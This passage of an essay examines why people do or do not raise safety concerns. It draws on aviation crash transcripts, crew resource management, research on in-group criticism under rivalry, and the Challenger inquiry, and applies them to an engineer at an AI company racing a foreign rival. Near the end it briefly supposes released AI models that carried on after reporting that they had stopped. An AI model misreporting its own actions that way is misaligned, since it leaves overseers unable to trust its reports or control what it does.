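How much silence researchers find depends on how they ask. In *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, between 74% and 96% of cancer staff said they would speak up to a supervisor who failed to check a prescription, depending on the details of the scenario. The airline crew, who were recalling real occasions, had spoken up on only half of them. The jobs and hazards differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap fits the earlier evidence that people overstate how readily they speak up. Recalled figures have problems too, because someone may easily remember confronting a captain and forget a small doubt she let pass.

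Noort and colleagues calculated that people raised safety concerns 44% of the time on average, across the 24 studies that gave a figure. This is close to the airline result and to the plank experiments, where about half of the worried participants spoke. But part of the agreement comes from how the average was calculated. To combine the studies, Noort and colleagues converted ratings into percentages, so an answer of 3 on a five-point scale became 50%, even though a person who gives that answer may not have raised half of their concerns.

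Most of this research also cannot separate cause from effect. Noort and colleagues found that 38 of 50 studies relied on associations, either correlations or themes from interviews. An engineer whose manager thanked her for her last warning will probably rate her team as safe, but in that case she spoke up first and felt safe afterwards. Edmondson recognised this in 1999, noting that a team feels even safer each time someone takes a risk and isn't punished. A survey taken only once cannot show whether the speaking up or the feeling of safety came first.

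Another weakness is that researchers often treat silence as the absence of voice. Suppose one engineer notices ten problems and raises five, while her colleague notices one and raises it. The first engineer would seem more outspoken than her colleague in a survey that counted only warnings, and more silent in one that counted only withheld concerns. Schwappach and Niederhauser avoided this by asking separately how often staff had concerns, how often they voiced them and how often they held them back. This also let them identify people who said nothing because they had noticed nothing.

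Some silence is temporary. Okuyama and colleagues describe nurses who, when a problem was not urgent, first collected facts, ran small tests or worked behind the scenes. If the engineer spends a week repeating her test before writing to her manager, a questionnaire she answers that week may count her as silent.

More speaking up does not always improve safety. Kingston and colleagues describe interviews with 30 members of intensive care teams, who saw possible drawbacks in a very open atmosphere. The decision-maker could receive too much input, competing opinions could leave the team unsure of the plan, and some people might use their freedom to criticise colleagues unproductively. Only a few of the studies in Okuyama and colleagues' review directly examined whether speaking up improved patient outcomes.

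These surveys also leave out almost everything beyond the workplace. Noort and colleagues extracted 256 influences on speaking up from the research they reviewed, and only three belonged to the external environment: a Confucian national culture, media coverage and national guidelines.

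## Cockpit recordings and the training that followed

A cockpit voice recorder, unlike a survey, captures what the crew said while the danger was developing. A captain who ignored a warning could die along with everyone else.

### United Airlines Flight 173

On 28 December 1978, a DC-8 with 189 people on board was approaching Portland, Oregon. When the crew lowered the landing gear, they heard a loud thump, and the lights for the main wheels did not come on. Corrosion had let one leg fall freely, which broke a switch. The wheels were down, and indicators on the wings showed them locked. The captain circled for about an hour while the crew worked on the problem and the flight attendants prepared passengers for a rough landing. The plane then ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing ten people.

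The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents in the United States. Its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979) blamed the captain for failing to monitor the fuel and to respond to what his crew told him about it. When the plane began circling, it had about 13,300 pounds of fuel and was burning about 220 pounds a minute, so it could stay in the air for roughly an hour.

AVweb's *Close-Up*, a reprint of the report, gives the time of each remark. Shortly before 5:50 pm, the first officer asked twice how much fuel was left and was told 5,000 pounds, enough for about 23 minutes. When the captain then planned on another 15 minutes in the air, the first officer said, "Fifteen minutes?" The flight engineer said this would "really run us low on fuel here". At 6:02 he mentioned they had about 3,000 pounds left. The captain said "Okay" and began discussing what to do if the gear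 collapsed on landing. Four minutes later, the first officer told the captain they were about to lose an engine, and the captain asked why.

Linguists call this softened way of speaking mitigated speech. The first officer asked questions and the flight engineer stated quantities, which left the captain to draw the conclusion himself. Neither man told him that 3,000 pounds of fuel would last less than 14 minutes and that he had to land immediately. According to the NTSB, the first officer expressed a direct view only after an engine had failed, when he said, "Get this ... on the ground."

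An authority gradient is a difference in power that makes it hard for a junior person to challenge a senior one. The NTSB wrote that a captain's stature and management style may put subtle pressure on his crew to think as he does. But it did not establish that the other two men had kept worries to themselves. They may not have understood how serious the situation was, and the NTSB thought they would have mentioned the time remaining if they had been aware of it. According to a later note printed with AVweb's copy, though, the first officer knew the plane was low on fuel and failed to express his concerns convincingly.

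The NTSB faulted the captain for not responding properly to his crew's "advisories" about fuel, but also found that neither man had conveyed any concern about running out until the accident was inevitable. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company who reports only that a model misbehaved in a small share of runs may believe she has warned her manager, who may remember only a statistic.

### Transcripts from 172 accidents

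In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) analysed published transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. The accidents involved airlines from 42 countries and killed 11,001 people. The transcripts contained 14,128 conversational turns (everything one person says before somebody else speaks) by captains, first officers and flight engineers.

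Research assistants marked a turn as safety voice if the speaker raised a possible danger or expressed concern. Routine checklist talk did not count. They then looked at the next three turns and scored how other people had responded:

| Response | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | −1 | A first officer said that the plane looked too high. The captain said that it was okay now. |
| Ignored | 0 | A first officer said that the plane was low on its approach path. The captain answered only "Yeah" and "Okay". |
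| Affirmed | 1 | A first officer doubted that they could run up the engines much before take-off. The captain agreed and told him to do his best. |
| Acted on | 2 | On United 173, the first officer said that they could not reach any airport. The captain told him to declare an emergency. |

Somebody mentioned a danger in 170 of the 172 accidents. A bomb destroyed Air India 182, one of the two exceptions, so its crew probably had no danger to mention. On average, about 14% of the turns in a transcript contained a warning.

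Responses averaged 0.89, close to the score for agreeing with the speaker. Colleagues responded well every time in about half of the accidents, but poorly at least twice in 33 of them. Before the crash of Kalitta 808, for example, the flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the captain was looking for a strobe light to guide the landing.

Noort and colleagues conclude that failure to speak up does not explain most accidents, and that training should also improve how people listen. Crews voiced fewer warnings in transcripts where responses were poorer, but response quality accounted for only about 4% of the variation between transcripts. The comparison used averages for whole transcripts, so it cannot show that poor responses discouraged later warnings.

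The figure of 170 is less impressive than it looks, because an accident counted if anyone gave a single warning at any point. The United 173 remark in the table received the highest score for listening, even though it came about two minutes before the crash, when the engines were already failing. Noort and colleagues acknowledge that crews often spoke too late.

They also contrast their result with the earlier finding that people raise about 44% of their safety concerns, but that figure counts concerns, whereas theirs counts accidents. A crew that had ten worries and mentioned one would be among the 170. The transcripts don't record unvoiced worries, so they show that complete silence is rare in crashes, but not that people seldom withhold a concern.

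Listening well does not always save a plane either. On SAS 751, the first officer repeatedly said that the engines had problems, and the crew recognised this. But the engines had taken in ice, and the crew could not fix them.

In *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) went on to examine what useful listening involves. They distinguish engaging with a warning, by acting on it or working out what it means, from dismissing it or giving it only a token acknowledgement. The captain's "Okay" at 6:02 seems to be a token acknowledgement. An executive who thanks an engineer for her test result and moves to the next item would be doing much the same.

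### The missing flights that landed safely

Every transcript in the study came from an accident, so the study leaves out flights on which a warning prevented one. The transcripts therefore can't be used to measure how much speaking up helps.

Suppose crews face a serious danger on 1,000 flights. On 900 of them somebody gives a clear warning, and 5% of those flights crash. On the other 100 nobody gives one, and half crash. Investigators would then have 95 recordings, 45 of which contain a clear warning. Anyone who heard only those recordings might conclude that warnings make little difference, although in this example they cut the risk of a crash from 50% to 5%.

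Noort and colleagues recognise this problem and explain that airlines closely guard data from normal flights and close calls. The way recorders work makes it worse. As Cookson (2025) explains, a crash cuts the electrical power and stops the recorder, which preserves the audio. After a less serious event, the power may stay on and the recorder can record over the conversation that investigators need. According to Cookson, in *CVR data unavailable*, the NTSB listed 34 events in 2018 in which this had happened. The European Union has since required large new aircraft to carry recorders that hold 25 hours of audio. Confidential incident reports capture some close calls, but they again depend on what people remember and how they want to appear.

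AI companies could leave the same gap in the public record, because outsiders may never hear of a warning that led to a delay and a quiet repair.

### Crew resource management

After the Portland crash, the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to urge airlines to train captains in "participative management" and the rest of the cockpit crew in assertiveness. In the same year, NASA held a workshop on authority in the cockpit. *Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026) describes the workshop as the usual starting point for crew resource management (CRM), which teaches crews to use all the people, information and equipment available to them. United was one of the first airlines to adopt it.

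A simplified version for the Portland flight might have gone like this:

1. The captain divides up the work, so that one person flies, another investigates the landing gear and somebody watches the fuel. The NTSB found that apparently nobody on Flight 173 had this last job.
2. He sets a time by which they must start their approach, whether or not they have solved the problem.
3. He explains his plan and asks what he has missed.
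4. A crew member who sees a danger states the fact, what it means and what should happen next: "We have fourteen minutes of fuel, so we need to turn towards the airport now."
5. The captain acts on this or explains why he disagrees.
6. If he does neither, the crew member repeats the warning more firmly.

The captain is responsible for four of these steps. Assertiveness training for juniors covers only the fourth and sixth steps, and even a blunt warning achieves little if the captain does not respond to it.

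CRM training developed slowly and piecemeal, according to Pollitt and colleagues. Early courses took place mostly in classrooms and focused on individual attitudes and leadership style. In the mid-1980s the focus shifted to the crew as a team, and in the early 1990s it widened to include cabin crew, dispatchers and maintenance staff. Airlines later built CRM into technical training, and it came to cover how crews catch errors and anticipate threats.

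Airlines also had to deal with what might happen after the flight to a pilot who questioned a captain. In 1996 a Continental Airlines captain approaching Houston rejected his first officer's request to abandon the landing. The first officer did not challenge him, and the plane crashed. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the NTSB then wanted airlines to make clear to pilots that they would face no repercussions for appropriate questioning. The FAA responded with guidance that management must support a safety culture.

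### Whether the training works

Researchers commonly evaluate training by whether trainees liked it, whether they learned anything, whether they behaved differently and whether the organisation's results improved. Trainees tend to like CRM, but it less reliably improves the other three outcomes.

Salas, Burke and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management training in *Team training in the skies* (2001). Trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and changed their behaviour as intended, but the reviewers could not determine the training's true impact. A 2006 follow-up, *Does crew resource management training work?*, reviewed 28 accounts from aviation and other fields, including medicine and nuclear power. Trainees still liked the courses, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed. The reviewers again could not establish whether the training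 had made organisations safer.

Pollitt and colleagues find little sign that researchers have filled this gap since. They also report complaints that airlines have reduced CRM, which is meant to improve how people work together, to a compliance exercise sometimes delivered by e-learning. The reviewers' criticism is more credible because they include airline captains and CRM trainers, who have some interest in the training's survival.

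Supporters can point to a United DC-10 that lost its hydraulic systems over Iowa in 1989. The crew and an off-duty captain travelling as a passenger worked together to reach Sioux City, where almost 200 people survived the crash landing. The case shows how valuable teamwork can be, but nobody knows how the same crew would have done without CRM. Comparing accident rates before and after 1980 does not isolate the effect of CRM either, because aircraft, navigation and warning systems improved over the same period.

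Noort and colleagues also used the transcripts to compare crews before and after CRM began, which they dated to roughly 1981, although airlines adopted it at different times. The proportion of turns containing a warning fell after that date, although they had expected it to rise, while responses to warnings became more favourable. In their conclusion, they write that speaking up improved, which contradicts their results.

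Better listening could explain the fall, because a first officer whose captain responds at once doesn't need to repeat himself. CRM may also have prevented the accidents in which crews would have communicated best, which would have removed those flights from the data. But if older transcripts more often covered only the last moments of a flight, they would also contain a higher proportion of warnings. The strength of the evidence that listening improved is also unclear. The test result printed in the article would arise by chance about one time in five, but the article gives odds of less than one in a thousand. The discrepancy may be due to a misprint.

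### Korean Air and explanations based on culture

Korean Air had a series of fatal crashes in the 1990s and then became much safer. Malcolm Gladwell's *Outliers* (2008) popularised the idea that Korean deference to superiors had contributed to the airline's accidents by leading junior pilots to hint at danger instead of stating it plainly.

The airline's recovery is a poor test of this idea. National culture changes slowly, so a rapid improvement suggests that training and management matter a great deal. But the cultural explanation also fits, because the training may have taught pilots to overcome a national habit. An airline in crisis may also change its managers, training and maintenance at about the same time, which makes it hard to credit any one of them.

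American crews deferred to their captains too. According to the AVweb note, the NTSB found that some captains in accidents from the 1960s and 1970s treated colleagues as underlings who "should speak only when spoken to". Those findings helped prompt CRM in the United States. The first officers at Portland and Houston also flew for American airlines. Softened speech in a Korean cockpit is therefore weak evidence of a specifically Korean problem.

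The transcripts partly support the cultural explanation. Noort and colleagues used an index of power distance, meaning how far people accept inequalities of power as legitimate or unavoidable. When an airline's home country scored 50 points higher, the odds that a junior crew member's speaking turn contained a warning were about a third lower. Captains, by contrast, raised dangers more often. A 20-point difference would reduce the junior's odds by about 15%, which is too little for deference to fully explain an airline's crashes.

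Captains from countries with high power distance were not clearly worse at listening, though the researchers had expected them to be. The power distance index is a crude measure. It gives each country a single score, and the researchers, who did not know the pilots' nationalities, assigned scores by the country where the airline was registered.

Power distance also concerns deference to rank, not national pride. Employees in a country where people defer little to bosses may still hesitate to embarrass a company the public regards as a national champion, and the cockpit evidence cannot show whether they do.

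## Studies of criticism when a group faces an outside rival

Social psychologists have studied how groups treat their critics and what changes when the group feels threatened. This work is closer to the engineer's situation than the earlier studies of nurses and pilots, who were not racing a foreign competitor.

### Criticism from insiders and outsiders

People take criticism of their group better from a fellow member than from an outsider who makes the same point. The psychologist Matthew Hornsey calls this the intergroup sensitivity effect. In one of his early experiments, Australians read a script of positive or negative comments about Australia. Some learned that the speaker was Australian, others that the speaker came from another country. They tolerated the Australian's criticism surprisingly well and were more defensive about the foreigner's.

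Hornsey and Imani (2004), in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, ran three experiments to find out whether a critic's identity or experience mattered more. A foreigner who had lived and worked in Australia for several years met as much defensiveness as one who had never been there, according to the University of Queensland (2004). Adelman and Verkuyten (2020), in *Rules of engagement*, cite Hornsey and Imani for the idea that people expect a fellow member to have better motives. If managers think of their company as a national one, they may therefore trust the motives of an engineer who is a citizen more than those of an immigrant colleague who reports the same test result.

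In *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures*, Thürmer, McCrea and Beck (2025) tested the effect on 2,207 people in Canada, China and Japan. They registered their plan before collecting data. Each person read four hostile comments, two about their own country and two about another. In each pair, one writer belonged to the criticised nation and one did not. Readers rated the comments and then decided how many lottery tickets, up to 12, to give each writer. They received half as many tickets as they awarded, so giving a writer fewer tickets also left them with fewer.

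In all three countries, people rated a foreigner's criticism of their nation as less constructive than a compatriot's and gave the foreigner fewer tickets. The effects were modest. If the differences in individual ratings followed a bell curve, about 63% of people would have found the compatriot's comment more constructive, where 50% would mean no effect. On the same assumption, about 58% would have given the compatriot more tickets. The gap was larger in China than in Canada or Japan on every measure.

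*Data from Message Source Effects on Rejection and Costly Punishment of Criticism* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2025) includes the text of all four comments. They are crude insults, nothing like a safety warning, and one calls the nation's people "dim-witted". The compatriot wrote "we" where the foreigner wrote "they", so the compatriot was also insulting himself. A test result differs from an insult because a sceptical manager can ask someone else to repeat the test, whatever he thinks of the person who reported it.

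National pride may not be the cause either. How strongly people identified with their country made no significant difference to the effect. Canadians and Japanese also gave lower ratings to outside critics of a country that wasn't their own, which looks more like following a rule of manners than defending their own group. Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, had already found that bystanders reacted even more strongly than members of the criticised group.

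### When the group feels threatened

Critics from inside a group can lose their advantage over outside critics when the group faces a rival. Ariyanto, Hornsey and Gallois (2010), in *United we stand*, reported that the intergroup sensitivity effect, the difference in how people treat inside and outside critics, depends on conflict between groups. *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism* (Adelman and Dasgupta, 2018) reported three experiments in which inside critics were normally more persuasive than outsiders, but lost that advantage when listeners felt their group was under threat.

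Their results suggest that threat makes people suspicious of an inside critic's motives. The engineer has a similar fear that if she reports a fault, her colleagues will wonder why she is raising it now, with a competitor so close behind. In the model from the first section, their suspicion lowers h, her chance of a hearing. It could also raise C if they decide that she is disloyal, but persuasion experiments don't measure punishment. A critic who has lost her insider's advantage may still be heard, but she is no more persuasive than an outsider would be.

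Adelman and Dasgupta also found that reminding people of the importance of dissent and free speech made criticism more persuasive, even under high threat. An executive could do something similar by opening a release meeting with a request for objections, much as the encouraging surgeon did with his students. This takes little effort, but the effect may not last long in a company where staff hear about the competitor every day.

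Suspicion probably also depends on whether the critic sounds like the rival. *Social Identity and Dissent* found in experiments that left- and right-leaning Israelis punished dissent more when it moved towards the opposing camp's view. Those who identified strongly with their own camp punished it most. Participants also expected harsher treatment for this kind of dissent. If the rival country's government has been calling for AI companies to slow down, an engineer who asks for a month's delay may seem to be repeating that government's position. She can argue that careful testing makes her company better if the rival is known for cutting corners. The experiments support this too, since strong identifiers were more willing to break with their own camp when doing so set them against the other one. The camps were political groups within one country, though, and a foreign adversary might provoke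 a stronger reaction.

In other experiments, people thought that members who criticised their group in front of outsiders harmed it more than members who criticised it privately within the group. An engineer who goes to a newspaper can expect this reaction, because the rival can also read the story.

### Loyal dissent

The experiments so far suggest that rivalry makes things harder for critics, but the psychologist Dominic Packer gives a reason to expect more criticism from loyal people, at least some of the time. *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (Packer, 2008) distinguishes dissent, which means challenging a group's norm in order to change it, from disengagement, which means distancing oneself from the group. Members who identify strongly with a group usually conform more than others, but Packer's normative conflict model predicts that they will dissent when they believe a norm is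 harming the group.

*Loyal Deviance* (Packer and Chasteen, 2010) reports four studies of dissent among people who identify strongly with their group. In one, people recalled past disagreements within their groups, and strong identifiers said they had spoken up for the group's sake. Such recollections may be flattering, so two experiments varied what people thought about before they were asked whether they would express disagreement. Strong identifiers were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm the group, but not after thinking about how it could harm individuals.

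A patriotic colleague may therefore be unmoved if the engineer tells him that the model could hurt some of its users, yet support her if she says that a public failure would set the country back. She might have to present a danger to people as a danger to the nation to get any support.

An outside rival can strengthen loyal dissent by making people worry about their group's future. *To dissent and protect* tested whether this worry, which psychologists call collective angst, leads members to speak against the majority view. Among Republicans who disagreed with a view common in their party, those who identified strongly with the party were more willing to say so than those who identified weakly, but only if the common view made them anxious about the party's future. The engineer's colleagues are probably already anxious about the country's future, so their willingness to dissent depends on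 whether they think the hidden fault or the delay threatens it more.

A close deadline may make loyal staff worry more about delaying the release. According to *The Motivational Dynamics of Dissent Decisions*, people who identify strongly with a group are torn between keeping it stable in the short term and improving it in the long term. In two experiments, they were more willing to dissent than weak identifiers when prompted to think more abstractly, which favours long-term goals. Staff who are three weeks from a release are likely to be thinking about the short term. On this evidence, the best time to ask loyal staff what could go wrong is before the company announces a release date.

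Loyalty can also lead people to hide wrongdoing. Ashokkumar (2019) studied people who felt "fused" with their political party, or roughly, at one with it. Strongly fused participants were willing to contemplate extreme steps to protect the party's reputation, such as tampering with incriminating evidence. Unlike in Packer's situation, a member had already done something wrong and exposure would embarrass the party. An unreleased model with a possible fault mostly resembles Packer's situation, since the company can still avoid embarrassment by fixing the fault. After the release, when people are using the model and ministers have praised it, the engineer's colleagues have more reason to cover the fault up.

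Kellogg Insight's *Bucking the Party Line May Not Be as Perilous as People Think* reports that political partisans overestimate how badly their own side will react if they abandon one of its positions, partly because they fear appearing disloyal. In a working paper on this research, Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues found that people made more accurate predictions after briefly reflecting on their past loyalty to the group. The engineer may also be overestimating C. But I expect her fears to be better founded than the partisan's, because changing one's mind about gun control doesn't hold up anyone's work, whereas her warning could delay a release that her colleagues' bonuses and promotions may depend on.

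### Chinese-American scientists under investigation

Nobody risked a career in these experiments, but American scientists of Chinese origin did after 2018, when the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative to stop what it called Chinese economic espionage. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) write in *Caught in the Crossfire* that the programme mostly targeted academics over "research integrity", such as failing to disclose Chinese connections on grant applications. It openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against two dozen. Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, was one of those charged. His laboratory closed after his arrest in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all the charges against him a year later.

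Between December 2021 and March 2022, the researchers surveyed 1,304 Chinese-American academics:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Feared conducting research | 42% |
| Wished to avoid applying for federal grants (among those who had held them) | 45% |
| Had thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Wanted to contribute to US leadership in science and technology | 89% |

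The last figure shows that the same people can be both afraid and loyal. Most respondents wanted the country to succeed, and many were considering what Hirschman called exit, either by withdrawing from its grants or by leaving the country. The survey had no question about whether respondents had kept quiet about a danger, so it is not evidence that safety warnings go unspoken. The closest question was about why people felt unsafe, and 31% answered that others might report what they said or did to the American or Chinese government.

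Fear also spread far beyond the people the government investigated. Of the 445 respondents who intended to avoid federal grants, 84% said they were afraid of legal liability for mistakes on forms. Respondents who expressed more fear were more likely to want to avoid grants or leave, but their views of their university's leadership did not significantly predict either. A supportive dean may be unable to reassure people much about federal prosecutors, and an AI executive might have the same difficulty.

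These percentages are probably too high. The Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's case, distributed the survey through professional associations, and people who felt affected were more likely to answer. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this would exaggerate the harm. Respondents also had other reasons for fear, and 65% cited anti-Asian hate and violence.

Xie and colleagues report that the movement of scientists from the United States to China sped up after 2018, but their own yearly counts of departures only partly support this. The number leaving rose by about 49% between 2015 and 2018 and by about 40% between 2018 and 2021. More people left each year, but growth did not speed up, and the pandemic disrupted travel in the later period.

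The department dropped the programme's name in early 2022, but the fear seems to have continued. *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy* (2026) still describes Chinese scientists as living under the threat of investigation. An AI company that becomes a national symbol may attract similar scrutiny. An engineer there with family in the rival country would have more to fear from a charge of disloyalty than a colleague without such ties, even if both had found the same fault.

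### When rivalry silences critics and when it moves them to speak

The two predictions are partly about different people, so both can be right about the same company. Adelman and Dasgupta studied listeners, who became more suspicious under threat, while Packer studied potential critics, who became more willing to speak when they thought the group was harming itself. Rivalry may raise V, the value a patriotic engineer puts on preventing the harm, while lowering her chance of being heard. If suspicion halves that chance, V has to double for her to be as willing to speak as before.

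Staff are more likely to stay silent when they see delay as the main danger to the country, the release is close, and the warning resembles something the rival has been saying. People whose loyalty others already doubt are also more likely to stay silent. Loyal staff should be more willing to speak when they believe a failure would help the rival more than a delay would, and when the company still has time to fix the problem. What executives say also matters, as management's attitude to safety did among the disability care workers. Arguments about racing China could encourage or discourage warnings, depending on whether executives describe a reliable model as part of winning.

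Most of these studies measured reactions to a critic who had already spoken, but suspicion can keep the engineer quiet only if she expects it. The Israeli experiments and Spelman's work suggest that people do anticipate such reactions, though not always accurately. The studies of loyal dissent examined the decision to speak more directly, but they mostly asked people what they would be willing to do. In Noort's plank experiments, encouragement affected what people imagined doing far more than what they did.

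Researchers have replicated some of these findings much better than others. The study in three countries and *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (White, Bray and colleagues, 2023) both found that people prefer inside critics to outside ones. Thürmer and McCrea cite two registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan before the results exist, that also confirm this preference. Neither report tested whether a threat removes it, which is the question that matters most for a company in a race.

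## Inquiries into NASA's shuttle disasters

NASA lost two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, with seven people aboard each. Engineers had raised concerns beforehand about the fault that destroyed each shuttle, and official inquiries recorded what happened to their warnings. The shuttle programme was a source of far more national pride than a hospital or an airline is.

An accident inquiry can demand documents, question witnesses under oath and establish the order of events, sometimes to the minute. Its main weakness is hindsight. Investigators know which of many worries turned out to matter, so the warnings about it look clearer than they did at the time. After the Challenger disaster, President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes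 a pattern of damage to the booster seals as "easily recognizable" in retrospect. But shuttle engineers were also worried about other parts, including the brakes and tyres.

Witnesses also know the outcome, have reputations to protect, and may remember things differently. Allan McDonald, who worked for the company that made Challenger's boosters, spoke up briefly during a conference call the night before the launch. Two NASA managers testified that they took his remark as support for launching. McDonald testified that he spent the next half hour arguing for delay.

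### The evidence about the seals

Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against hot gas. From late 1982, NASA classed these joints as parts that had no reliable backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Inspectors found gas damage to the rings after the second flight and often from 1984 onwards, though the designers had expected none.

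In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its seals at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch up to then. Gas got past the first O-ring in two joints and turned the grease behind it black. Thiokol then tested how well a squeezed ring sprang back when the metal around it moved. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes.

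The Rogers Commission later compared all the earlier flights and found damage or soot at these joints on all four flights at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or warmer. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven affected would have been about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission drew the line between warm and cold after seeing the data.

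A change in leak testing may also have contributed to the damage. NASA had begun testing the joints at a higher air pressure, which blew holes in the protective putty, and all four cold flights came after that change. But the commission's list of flights shows that cold still mattered. Of the 15 flights after the change, all four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the eleven warmer ones. The night before the launch, the managers looked only at flights with damage, which showed no obvious link with temperature.

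Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialised in the seals, had warned his vice president in July 1985 that the company could lose a flight. Thiokol set up a team to fix the problem, but the team complained of delays and too little help. Another engineer, Robert Ebeling, came to believe Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had a solution. When the commission asked if he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

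### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch time next morning would be about 26°F (−3°C). The Rogers Commission used testimony to reconstruct what followed, in Eastern time:

- **8:45 pm.** Thiokol's engineers presented their charts by telephone to managers in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which ran the booster project for NASA. Boisjoly said that a cold ring would seal a gap less like a sponge than like a brick. Asked to put a number on the danger, he said he couldn't. Somebody pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also left soot. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended waiting until the seals reached 53°F.
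- **About 10 pm.** George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by this, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, objected to a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch. By his own account, he may have said that it could delay the launch until April.
- **10:30 pm.** Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty, with the line muted. One engineer sketched the joint again and Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers then decided to recommend the launch.
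- **11 pm.** Thiokol read out its new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle work, asked if anybody disagreed. Nobody answered.
- **11:30 pm.** Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, about rough seas in the area where ships would recover the boosters. They did not mention the seals. Mulloy testified that he regarded the matter as settled at his own level.

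Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off. The launch director, the head of the Kennedy Space Center, NASA's head of space flight and Aldrich all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

Lund said he reversed his position because the burden of proof had shifted. Thiokol had always had to show that its motor was ready to fly, but that evening he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that it would fail, and they could not.

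Boisjoly spoke repeatedly and forcefully, so the case is not simply one of silence. The warnings before the launch met different fates:

| Warning | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Ebeling's view that Thiokol should stop shipping motors | He told fellow engineers, but nobody with the power to act. |
| Thiokol's advice to wait for warmer seals | Marshall's managers challenged it and Thiokol's managers overruled it. Nobody passed it to the top of NASA. |
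| The engineers' opposition after their managers' reversal | Nobody voiced it on the call, even when Reinartz asked. |
| Another contractor's concern about ice on the launch pad | Its managers said they could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. NASA's managers did not take this as advice against launching. |

The engineers' silence at 11 pm may have mattered. Because Thiokol had muted the line, Marshall had not heard them arguing against the reversal. William Lucas, the head of Marshall, testified that he would have objected to the launch had he known that nearly all of them opposed it. That is easy to say afterwards, and McDonald had in any case kept arguing in person with Mulloy and Reinartz. But even one objection from Utah would have made it harder for anyone to report that everybody agreed.

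Boisjoly's explanation has more to do with futility than fear. He said that managers had the right to decide after hearing an engineer, that he had given his view, and that there was no point in doing more. In the model from the first section, his chance of a hearing (h) had fallen almost to zero.

### Vaughan's normalization of deviance

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer, and that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself. The press turned this into a story of managers who knowingly broke safety rules to launch on time.

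The sociologist Diane Vaughan started from the same assumption. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recalls that she was looking for an example of organisational misconduct and chose three of the most controversial apparent rule violations to study closely. She found that the managers had followed NASA's rules. For instance, Mulloy had placed a formal restriction on launches after severe seal damage in 1985, then waived it for every later flight. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, commission members mistook such waivers for reckless disregard of requirements, but the waivers were part of a formal NASA process.

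Vaughan went on to reconstruct decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, drawing on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. She called the pattern she found the normalization of deviance. It works roughly like this:

1. Inspectors find damage that nobody had expected.
2. Engineers analyse it and conclude that the part can tolerate it.
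3. Managers accept the damage as a known risk, and the shuttle flies again.
4. The shuttle returns safely, which seems to confirm the analysis. The engineers judge the next surprise against this new standard instead of the original design.

In 1984 Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring, and tests showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA accepted this thin margin of about 5%. In April 1985 a ring in another joint lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The engineers concluded that this ring had never sealed properly and that leak tests at a higher pressure would catch the problem in future, and the flights continued.

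Vaughan doubts that managers knowingly traded safety for schedule, partly because the engineers had accepted the damage too. In her 1996 book, quoted in Times Higher Education, she writes that engineers and managers "together developed a definition of the situation" that let them carry on. The commission's evidence supports her. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying. In December, seven weeks before he argued against the launch, McDonald asked NASA to close the seal problem in its tracking system. Boisjoly testified that some test results had made him comfortable with flying under normal conditions. The commission also wrote that managers at Thiokol and Marshall did not appear to believe the erosion was critical.

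Vaughan's account explains the years before the accident better than the night before the launch, when the engineers no longer accepted the risk as normal. A tight schedule can also influence managers who follow the rules, leading them to demand more evidence for a delay than for a launch without consciously deciding to gamble. Vaughan includes production pressure among the causes of normalization, so she and the commission disagree more about what the managers intended than about whether they were under pressure.

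Normalization can also stop a concern from forming. If the engineer's AI company had already released three models that sometimes carried on after reporting that they had stopped, and no harm had followed, she might record her test result as normal.

### Columbia and the missing images

Foam had come off the shuttle's fuel tank on many flights. During Columbia's launch in January 2003, a large piece hit the left wing. According to a NASA case study (2011), the analysts who examined the launch film had never seen so large a strike so late in the ascent, and none of the 12 camera sites had a clear picture of the impact or any damage. One site had lost track of the shuttle and another was out of focus, according to the inquiry's text on Spaceflight Now.

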